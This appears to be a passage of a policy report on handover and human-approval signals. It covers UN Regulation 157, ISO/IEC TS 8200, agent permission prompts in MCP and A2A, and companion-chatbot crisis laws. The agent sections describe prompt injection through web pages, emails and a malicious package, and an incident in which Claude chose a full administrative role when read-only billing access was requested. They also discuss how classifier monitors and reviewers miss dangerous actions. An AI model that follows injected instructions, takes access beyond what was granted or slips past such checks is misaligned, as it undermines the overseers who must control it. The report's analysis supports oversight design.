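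Governments agreed these rules, and a manufacturer needs official approval under them for each type of vehicle. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals.

### A narrow set of roads

The system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. *UN R157*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of vehicle rules, dates the original version, which had a 60 km/h limit, to January 2021 and the version that allows 130 km/h to January 2023. A system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop.

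The system is off whenever the driver starts the car. It can become active only if the driver deliberately switches it on, is in the seat with the belt fastened, and is available to take over. The system's self-check must also find no fault, the data recorder must work, and the road and weather must be suitable. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system must normally signal the driver to take over.

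### What triggers the demand

The United Nations text contains several kinds of trigger:

- a planned event, such as the exit at which the route leaves the motorway;
- an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck;
- a fault that prevents the system from meeting the regulation;
- a driver who unbuckles the seat belt, leaves the seat for more than a second or no longer appears to be available;
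- a driver who presses a pedal or switches on the indicator firmly enough to rule out an accident.

The system must recognise "all situations" in which it needs to hand control back to the driver. No test could confirm that, because nobody can list every situation on a motorway. But the manufacturer must also declare the types of situation that lead to a demand to take over, and an assessor can check each type. Testers can create most of these situations without knowing how the system interprets its camera images, for example by covering a lane marking, disconnecting a sensor or unbuckling a belt.

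### Ten seconds at motorway speed

A demand starts with a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. It must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and it must suspend anything unrelated to driving on the car's built-in screens. The warning must escalate within four seconds and include a vibration, unless the car is standing still. If the driver still does not respond, the system starts what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began.

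The table shows how far the car travels in that time if it keeps its speed until the manoeuvre starts and then brakes at 4 m/s², which the manoeuvre should not normally exceed.

| Stage | Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand begins | 0 s | 0 m | 0 m |
| Latest escalation | 4 s | 67 m | 144 m |
| Earliest start of the manoeuvre | 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |
| Standstill | 14 s at 60 km/h, 19 s at 130 km/h | 201 m | 524 m |

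For a planned event, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never reacts. At 130 km/h, the car must therefore issue the demand more than half a kilometre before the exit. Gentler braking would lengthen that distance. The regulation also permits the car to slow down during the ten seconds, which would shorten it.

The ten seconds are a minimum, so a manufacturer may give drivers longer. But after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, such as a loss of power, the manoeuvre may begin immediately. The manufacturer must declare which failures count as severe.

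### Why the car does not wait for the driver

For an unplanned event, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may be much closer than 361 metres. A system approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds at that speed. If the driver took three seconds to respond, only about 42 metres would remain, and stopping within them would require braking at almost 16 m/s², well beyond what an ordinary car can do.

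The regulation therefore requires the system itself to brake for a stationary obstacle. A car braking at 5 m/s², the rate on which the detection ranges are based, needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h. That leaves around 20 metres of the detection range, or half a second, for the system to react.

The signal works because the system, rather than the driver, guards against immediate danger. It must keep driving for the full ten seconds and handle whatever happens in that time, so the driver takes over a car that is still under control. In the earlier example of a doctor on call, by contrast, nothing else protected the patient in the meantime.

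### Checking that somebody can respond

The driver may look away from the road while the system is active, so the car has to monitor whether the driver could take over. Under the United Nations rules, it must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs in the past 30 seconds have shown that the driver is available. These signs can include blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of the car's controls. If the signs are missing, the system gives a distinctive warning. If the driver does not react suitably within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

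These allowances can total 55 seconds. If a driver falls asleep just after the last sign of alertness, the system may take 30 seconds to notice, warn for 15 more and then wait another ten before it starts to stop the car. At 130 km/h, the car travels almost two kilometres in that time with nobody able to take over. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the system drives alone.

The handover includes a second check. To switch the system off during a demand to take over, the driver has to hold the steering wheel, not just touch it, and the system has to confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting a gaze towards the road or the mirrors. Deliberate steering, or braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel, can also end automated driving.

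The regulation allows the system to limit the driver's control in two cases, although its introduction says that the driver can override the system at any time. If the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or ignore that input. It may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. These exceptions are reasonable on a motorway, where "collision" has a clear meaning and the sensors measure distance and speed directly. A similar exception for a language model would be much harder to justify, because the model would have to judge whether its operator's instruction was harmful.

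### Stopping when nobody responds

The minimum risk manoeuvre stops the car in the least risky place under the circumstances. This may be the hard shoulder, if the system can change lanes and traffic allows it, or otherwise the car's own lane. The system turns on the hazard lights, except during a lane change, and makes its warning to the driver more urgent. The driver can still take over at any point. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the car cannot move again without manual input. The driver cannot reactivate the system until they restart the car.

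The minimum risk manoeuvre reduces risk but does not quite reach a safe state, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. The risk is small in a traffic jam at 60 km/h but serious at 130 km/h, which is why faster systems must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. The manoeuvre also depends on the system continuing to steer and brake, unlike an emergency stop that cuts the power to a machine.

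### How long drivers need

Research with driving simulators suggests ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not all. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded more slowly when holding a device such as a phone or doing something that took their eyes off the road. They responded faster in urgent situations and after an earlier take-over in the same experiment.

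The finding on phones shows a gap in the regulation. The car must suspend other activities on its built-in screens, but it cannot switch off a phone in the driver's hand.

A takeover deadline has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take over a simulated car at about 113 km/h when nothing dangerous was happening. The median takeover time was 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about two seconds to nearly 26. At 130 km/h, a car that followed the timetable above would have stood still for more than six seconds before the slowest driver responded. Some drivers may have taken longer because they had no reason to hurry.

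A driver can take the wheel quickly and still drive badly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave inattentive drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Drivers with less notice decided faster but generally handled the situation worse. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to manual* that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automation ended. Regulation 157 requires the car to check the driver's attention at the moment of handover, but not to time the driver's recovery afterwards. It allows the car to reduce its steering support gradually after the handover, which may help, but does not require manufacturers to offer this.

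Like planted-error tests, these experiments probably overstate how well people respond in routine use, because participants often received several requests within an hour. A commuter who has had no request for three months may respond more slowly. Participants in a simulator also face no risk of injury if they respond badly.

### What approval tests check

Approval requires an audit of the manufacturer's documents, track tests in set situations, and a road test in ordinary traffic. On the track, testers verify that planned and unplanned events trigger a demand to take over, that the warning escalates, that the manoeuvre begins if nobody responds, and that the car reacts correctly to an unbuckled driver. The approval authority chooses the speeds and other details, so the manufacturer cannot prepare for one known test. The authority must also simulate a fault in at least one component, but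 it does not test several faults at once.

The road test checks normal driving well but takeover requests less well. Testers must override the system with the steering wheel, the accelerator and the brake. But the test only "recommends" including the events most likely to trigger a takeover request, which are tunnels, roadworks, toll stations and the end of the motorway. If these do not occur, the manufacturer can submit documents instead. The test can end after 16 hours once the car has met every mandatory situation. Even if no dangerous error occurred in 16 hours of automated driving, the true rate could be as high as about one every five hours, at 95% confidence. The audit must therefore supply most of the evidence about rare events.

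The audit is also the closest thing in Regulation 157 to an interpretability requirement. Assessors make spot checks to establish that the manufacturer's safety argument is "understandable and logical" and that the car implements it. The documents must cover how the system makes decisions, but the regulation does not require anyone to follow the workings of a neural network, and the driver only has to understand a picture of two hands on a wheel.

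The track and road tests measure the car's part in the handover precisely but hardly measure the driver's. Under the regulation, audit evidence may include tests with "real end users", but neither test programme requires a given share of drivers to take over in time. A clause could require that at least 99% of ordinary drivers take over safely within ten seconds. Confirming this at 95% confidence would take a trial of 299 drivers with no failures, which is large but a modest expense for a car maker.

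Records from cars on the road could supplement such a trial by showing how long real drivers take to respond. Each car must store the time and cause of every transition demand, the start of every minimum risk manoeuvre and how the driver switched the system off. The working party in charge of the regulation was considering space for 2,500 entries, enough for roughly six months of use.

### The newer UN regulation

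The UN has since prepared a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents as the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The responsible UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the agreement six months to object. The text will become Regulation 185 at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do.

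The new rules still rely on a person in some vehicles. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs covers how a system should react to a police officer or another person directing traffic. A system in the ADSF-1 class may respond by transferring control to a "fallback user", the person who takes over when the system cannot continue. The experts had not fully worked out how ADSF-1 and a second class, ADSF-2, would differ when a system has to reduce risk by itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14 (UNR text)* (2026) records that they preferred to omit an explanation until the next phase of work.

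Approval also depends more on the manufacturer's reasoning. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley on a companion set of rules, contrasts a single fixed performance measure with a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A safety case suits vehicles as different as a driverless taxi and a lorry, for which one number might make no sense. But competent assessors may disagree about whether a manufacturer has justified giving the driver only eight seconds to take over, while a tester needs only a stopwatch to show that the car did so.

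China has kept the basic sequence in its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, published on the same day as the UN notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 system, which drives itself but may ask a person to take over, must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if that person does not. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### A general specification for controllability

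ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), attempts to describe control and handover for all kinds of automated AI systems. Under this specification, a system is controllable if it can represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions, which move it into a different state.

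The first condition is a limited form of interpretability. A controller needs to know which state the system is in, but not how the system computes its output. ISO/IEC notes that controllability can be important where the underlying techniques cannot provide full explainability. A standard could therefore require an opaque model to be controllable before research can explain how it works.

A "state" is one of a small number of stages of operation that designers choose to summarise the many combinations of values inside the system. The specification recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's task, last long enough to test, be observable by qualified people and be reachable through defined operations. The lane keeping system fits this scheme well, as the table shows.

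| Concept in ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Meaning | Example in a lane keeping system |
|---|---|---|
| State observation | Determining which state the system is in | A display shows whether the system is driving |
| State transition | A change from one state to another | Automated driving gives way to a demand, then to manual control or a standstill |
| Transfer of control | A new controller takes over the switches or other points where control is possible | The driver holds the wheel and the system switches off |
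| Cost of control | Resources used and effects on the surroundings | Time, distance and the disturbance to traffic behind |
| Out-of-control state | The system cannot receive or carry out instructions | A fault blocks the driver's commands |

The specification warns that either side may lack information about the other during a transfer of control. The system may be unable to detect whether the person is ready, and the person may not know what the system is still doing. Regulation 157 addresses the first problem by requiring the system to monitor the driver. It addresses the second by requiring a clear signal when the system switches off and by forbidding an automatic change to another function that keeps steering or driving the car. Otherwise, a driver might believe that the car was still driving itself when it was only assisting.

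ISO/IEC TS 8200 also says that a transfer should ideally take place within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, with little interruption to either side. "Reasonable" is no more testable here than "appropriate" is in the AI Act. The contents page lists requirements, levels of controllability, cost estimates and tests, and ISO/IEC describes the document as a basic framework. Someone still has to set numerical limits for each kind of product, as the UN did for cars.

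Unlike the AI Act, the specification allows the controller to be "another external agent" instead of a human. A second program that supervises the first could satisfy both conditions. A standard that aims to guarantee human oversight would have to add a requirement that the controller be human.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

The UN could set numerical requirements for the signal because motorway driving has four features: the system operates on a narrow class of roads, the car can stop, speed and distance determine the deadline, and the person in the driver's seat holds a driving licence. A general-purpose language model in its basic form has none of these features.

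The lack of defined limits on use causes the most trouble, because the other features depend on those limits. A car maker can list the situations in which its system must hand over control, but the provider of a general-purpose model cannot, because users might request tax advice, programming, medical answers or anything else. Testers also cannot choose representative cases from an undefined set.

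Whether stopping is safe also varies with the task. Withholding an answer about a holiday booking does no harm, but a program that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave some of them in neither place. The deadline varies even more, since a wrong answer may cause harm within a second if it controls another program, or after several months if it shapes a business plan. The time a car takes to reach an obstacle depends on its speed and distance, but no physical law relates a model's behaviour to the time remaining.

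The fourth feature is weaker than it looks even in cars, because a licence shows only that a person could once drive, and most driving tests do not cover taking over from an automated system. Regulation 157 compensates by requiring the system to check every few seconds that the driver is present and able to respond. Users of a language model need no qualification, and the system usually cannot detect whether anyone is still reading the screen.

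A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can restore some of these features by restricting what the product does. If the product may only propose refunds of up to €100, for example, the company can define the cases that need a person, treat "no payment" as the safe state, set a deadline for a reply and train the staff who receive the requests. A standard could require the company to declare these limits, as car makers must, and to block any action outside them. The time limit would then be set for the product's declared task, because no single limit could suit everything the underlying model can do.

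## Software agents that ask for approval

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Agents are most commonly used to write software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the company's API.

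A software agent can usually wait for a person to respond, unlike a car on a motorway. If it asks before deleting a database and nobody answers, it can leave the database in place. Choosing when to ask is difficult because people stop reading the requests when too many arrive.

### Permission prompts and clarifying questions

A permission prompt comes from the ordinary software around the model. This software checks each proposed action against a list of rules and, if a rule requires approval, holds the action until the user decides. A clarifying question comes from the model, which stops because the request is ambiguous or because the model lacks something it needs, such as a password.

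Permission prompts and the model's own questions to its user each catch problems that the other misses. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the model mistakes them for its user's. A model that follows such instructions is unlikely to ask its user about them, but a permission prompt still appears because the model does not control it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes files still in use because their names contain the word "old". A rule that permits deletion in that folder would allow this, and only the model could notice that the instruction was unclear.

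### One task from request to pause to resumption

Two open protocols (published rules for messages between programs) let an agent pause in a standard way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools, which run on servers, while the user works with a client, such as a coding program. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another.

MCP calls a request for information from the user "elicitation". A code example in the Model Context Protocol's *input_required* has a tool that tags a software release, which marks a version as final, only after the operator confirms. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to release version 2.0. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the task could run as follows:

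1. The model chooses the tagging tool, and the client sends the server a request containing the tag "2.0".
2. The server replies that it needs input. The reply contains a message for the user, a form with a yes-or-no field and a block of data that records where the task stopped. The original request is now over.
3. The client displays the form and shows which server is asking.
4. The user accepts, declines or cancels. Cancelling means dismissing the form without a choice, for example by closing the window.
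5. If the user accepts, the client sends the request again under a new number, together with the answer and the unchanged block of data. The server checks both and tags the release.

Until July 2026, the server had to send its own request to the client while it was still handling the client's request. The messages now carry all the data needed to resume the task, so the server doesn't have to store it while the user decides. This creates a risk that someone will reuse an old approval. The protocol therefore recommends that the data include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request, so that an approval to release version 2.0 cannot be used to release version 3.0.

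If the user never answers, the client has nothing to send back and the release stays untagged, so silence works as a refusal. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, similarly requires an agent to treat any answer it does not recognise as a cancellation.

A2A represents a pause as a task state. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, lists nine states, two of which, "input required" and "authentication required", interrupt the work. If a company's travel agent delegates a booking to an airline's agent, and the airline's agent needs a choice of fare, it moves the task to "input required" and waits. To learn of the request, the travel agent can keep a connection open, have the airline's agent send it a notification, or check the task at intervals. If it checks every ten minutes, the question may go unseen for up to ten minutes.

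### What the protocols leave open

The table compares what the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies with what it leaves to the model, the tool or the client. Most of the rules come from MCP's *Elicitation* (2026).

| | Fixed by MCP | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| When to ask | Nothing | Which actions need approval |
| The message | A readable explanation of why the server is asking | Whether the explanation is true and complete |
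| The display | The server's identity, with clear ways to decline or cancel | Layout, sound and prominence |
| The answer | Accept, decline or cancel | Whether a person gave it |
| The deadline | Nothing, though a short expiry is recommended | How long the person has |

Under the protocol, servers "may" ask the user for information, so a tool that never asks still conforms. Clients "should" implement user approval controls, but this is only a recommendation. An "accept" response therefore shows that the client sent it, but not that a person read the question. According to the documentation, tool developers should treat answers from the client as untrusted.

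The form can also bias the answer. MCP lets the server set a default value for any field and recommends that clients supporting defaults fill them in, so a server could send a form with "yes, release it" already ticked.

A2A also does not ensure that a person answers an agent's request for input. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines "input required" as a state in which the agent needs "additional user input", but the user of one agent may be another agent. In the booking example, the travel agent could choose the fare itself, and the airline's agent would not detect that the traveller had not chosen it. This is convenient for a fare, but the pause would be useless if the travel agent approved a payment that the traveller was supposed to approve.

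NIST, the US standards institute, launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative has three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity. None of them addresses when an agent should ask a person for approval. NIST's page, last updated on 18 February, lists requests for comment but no draft standard. According to the law firm Pillsbury, comments on agent security were due on 9 March and comments on identity on 2 April. Pillsbury expects that such standards could later influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions.

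### A rule for when to ask

A simple calculation shows when a question is worth the interruption. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *h* the share of errors that the person catches, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. Without a question, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*, because the person misses some errors. Asking is cheaper when

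*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a customer service agent is about to pay a €500 refund. 2% of such refunds are wrong, a supervisor catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each request for approval costs €2 in working time. Asking for approval saves 0.02 × 0.8 × €500 = €8 on average, which is more than it costs, so the agent should ask. If the supervisor is careless and catches only 13.6% of the wrong refunds, the saving falls to €1.36 and the agent should not ask, even though the refund is as risky as before.

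The formula leaves out correct actions that the person wrongly refuses, which would be a further drawback. It also treats requests as independent, but in practice each request can make the person less attentive to the next, so *h* falls as requests increase.

The rule is hard to apply when the possible loss is very large. Dividing both sides by *hL* shows that the agent should ask whenever *p* exceeds *c*/(*hL*). If deleting a company's database would cost €1 million, and the other figures stay the same, this threshold is one in 400,000. A tester would need about 1.2 million trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below that level. It is much simpler to require the agent to ask before every such deletion, however confident it is.

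### Whether models know when they are unsure

For ordinary actions, the rule depends on a good estimate of *p*. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that about 2% of the actions it gives a 2% chance of error go wrong. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gives every refund the same 2% chance of error may be perfectly calibrated but cannot identify which refunds need human approval.

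Selective prediction measures that second ability. The model answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains, and researchers record how often it answers and how often those answers are wrong. In an article published with the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI compared two small models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Its abstentions were better targeted, since it was right on 46% of the questions it answered, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

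Kalai and colleagues blame much of the problem on how developers grade models. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model scores better on average by guessing. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At a threshold of 90%, an error loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. This is close to the rule for asking, with the penalty in place of the loss.

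Better reasoning does not necessarily help. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should decline, for instance because a necessary fact is missing. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the figures are better evidence of a tendency in training than of how current agents behave.

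Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can set the threshold for asking for help without assuming that the model is calibrated. The developer collects cases with known correct answers and uses the model to score how implausible each of those answers is. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. In a new case, the system keeps every option that scores at or below the cutoff, and on average this set contains the correct option at least 90% of the time. The system asks for help if the set contains more than one option. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one.

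The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. An office agent encounters new software and new kinds of requests every month, and an attacker will look for inputs unlike any in the sample. The 90% is also an average over all cases, so the rate could be much lower for the few that involve serious harm.

Anthropic found that Claude Code, its coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The company interprets this as a sign that the agent has some ability to recognize when it is uncertain, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A stronger test would compare error rates on tasks where the agent asked with those on similar tasks where it did not.

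Only 11% of Claude Code's stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action, which also limits what its questions can do for safety. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information and test results (21%). Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons, and its privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

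### What people do with the prompts

The other uncertain quantity in the rule is *h*, the share of errors a person catches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts, either entirely or for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

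To measure attention directly, Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

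By the rule above, a question late in a long session is worth less than a third as much as one near the start. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The testers were probably less careful than engineers at work because none of their own code was at risk, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Still, the result fits the pattern of automation bias among clinicians.

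Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate automated classifier reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers had refused only six of the commands it missed, so adding a review by people like them would have raised the total only to 943. The announcement does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the study, so the 89% does not show how accurate it is overall.

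Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and it arrives before the user has clicked through many other prompts. Some of these rejections must reflect taste rather than the discovery of an error, so the figure does not measure *h*, but it does show that users will refuse when they care about the decision.

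### Why rare harms flood the reviewers

A developer could avoid most prompts by sending a person only the actions that a detector flags. This helps less than it seems to when harm is rare, a problem that also affected the probe for dangerous prompts. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- 99 of the 100 harmful actions raise an alarm;
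- 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions also raise one.

The reviewers receive 10,098 alarms, of which 99, or about one in 102, are real. At one minute each, the alarms take 168 hours to review, or 21 eight-hour working days.

In general, if *r* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

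Because *r* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% adds one real alarm, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% removes about 9,900 false ones and leaves about half of the remaining alarms real.

The arrangement stops only the harmful actions that both the detector and the reviewer catch. If the reviewers were no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, they would stop about 13 of the 99. After 100 false alarms in a row, they might do worse.

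Auto mode blocks actions that its classifier judges harmful and lets the agent look for a safer way to continue. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This intervention signal has an exact trigger that a tester could check in minutes. But repeated blocks mainly show that the agent is stuck, and a single harmful action that the classifier misses raises no alarm.

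### Whether a standard should require approval

The case for mandatory approval is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. A detector that misses 11% of dangerous commands, as auto mode did in the study, may be acceptable for work the user can restore from a backup, but not for a company's only copy of its records. Requiring approval also makes a named person responsible for the decision. That person does not share the model's particular weaknesses, whereas a classifier built on a similar model might miss an attack that fooled the model.

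Some attacks may be beyond any automated check. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running its tests. The command looks ordinary, but the download tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. Willison agrees that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 72 attack scenarios, tried ten times each, succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. With only 72 distinct scenarios, the true share that would succeed could still be as high as 4%. A person shown Willison's command would probably approve it too, so he proposes keeping agents away from data and tools that could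 cause harm.

Anthropic argued in February that it is too early to prescribe specific interaction patterns. It said that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that it would prefer regulators to ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. As evidence, it cites how users' behavior changes with experience. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. They seem to approve fewer actions in advance and instead supervise the agent as it works.

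Interruptions show that these users are watching, but not that interrupting prevents harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action. Interruption is also too slow for the worst cases, since a command that deletes a database may finish before the user has read it.

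Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer prompts. It reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Its data still make a convincing case against requiring approval for *every* action, and the 13.6% result is hard to reconcile with any standard that counts approval clicks as oversight.

These findings are not a reason to reject approval for a few consequential actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day and asks only before irreversible ones would ask about four times a day, far fewer requests than wore down the testers. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. A standard could require such reviews and leave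 routine actions to automated checks.

### What a standard could fix

The existing protocols supply most of a message format. A standard would have to add the fields a person needs to make a decision: the exact action, what it affects, whether it is reversible, the deadline, and what happens if nobody answers. Ordinary software should fill in the first two from the command, because a confused or manipulated model may describe its action wrongly. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An approver who saw only "grant billing access" would have had no reason to refuse. The standard should also forbid forms that preselect approval.

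Drafters need to classify actions to decide which ones require a person's approval. Syed and colleagues propose four tiers of risk. The highest covers irreversible harm in fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, and the next covers significant but recoverable harm, such as faulty code deployment. The lowest covers work that is easy to check. These tiers help in choosing safeguards for a whole product, but they are too coarse for single actions. A hospital's agent does nothing dangerous when it looks up visiting hours, even though it works in healthcare. A scheduling assistant can do irreversible harm if it emails private notes to every client.

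A standard could classify actions by their effects and require approval for any that are irreversible, spend more than a set amount, send confidential data outside the organisation or give the agent more access rights. The check must consider context, because the same command can send code to a private repository or publish it. It must also add up related actions, or an agent with a limit of €100 could make ten payments of €99 without approval.

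A standard could set a minimum sensitivity for alarms, such as 95%, and a maximum false alarm rate, such as 0.1%. An assessor could test a detector on 400 harmful and 10,000 harmless actions from many different sessions. The test would show with 95% confidence that the detector meets both limits if it missed at most 12 of the harmful actions and flagged at most four of the harmless ones. In the example with 1,000,000 actions, a detector exactly at the limits would raise about 1,095 alarms, of which 95 would be real. It would miss four more harmful actions than the detector in that example, but about one in 12 of its alarms would be real, compared with one in 102.

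The assessor would have to test the people separately. The method of the 1,053-tester study is suitable if the participants are the product's actual users and dangerous prompts appear as rarely as the standard expects in real use. The most important result is the share of harmful actions that the detector and the person together stop.

Logs would let an assessor check whether approval still works once the product is in use. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) points out that many organisations can show that a person overrode a system, but few can show what that person saw. Royce Priem replies that the system has to record some of these facts at the moment of decision, such as whether the action was still reversible, because they exist only then. A clause on approval could require logs to record the exact text on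 the screen, the model version, the person's answer and the time between display and answer. If most approvals of 30-line commands arrive within a second, an assessor can conclude without an experiment that people are not reading the commands.

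## Companion chatbots that must bring in a person

Companion chatbots may have to bring in a person because of something a user says, whereas software agents do so because of an action they are about to take. These chatbots imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship over many conversations, and some users tell them about suicidal thoughts. China, California and New York now require a response when this happens, but none of the three laws sets a detection rate or a time limit in minutes.

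### The Chinese duty of human takeover

China's internet regulator proposed the strictest requirement. The December 2025 draft of its rules required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm. The provider also had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, and report on takeovers in its safety assessment.

The final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), in force since 15 July, no longer includes the takeover duty. Article 13 sets two levels of response. If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the service must promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows a threat to life or health, such as suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene with "necessary measures", such as assistance, and promptly contact the guardian or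 emergency contact. The second level also applies to major financial losses.

Article 13 does not require an employee to read the conversation or speak to the user. On a lenient reading, an automated reply and an automated text message to a relative would be enough. The final text no longer mentions human takeovers, but providers must still employ content management staff suited to the size of the service, and their safety assessments must cover intervention.

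Having a person take over a conversation raises concerns about both staffing and the user's safety. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) call the draft duty "logistically complicated". They also cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger who suddenly appears in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

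As the takeover disappeared, the emergency contact became more important, so the law now brings in someone the user knows instead of someone the provider employs. The draft required contact details only from minors and elderly people, whereas Article 12 of the final text applies to users in general. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (Zhong, 2026) found that apps such as EVE and MoMood now ask adults for their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number.

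### What each law requires

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Both require the service to refer the user to a crisis line, but the user decides whether to call.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
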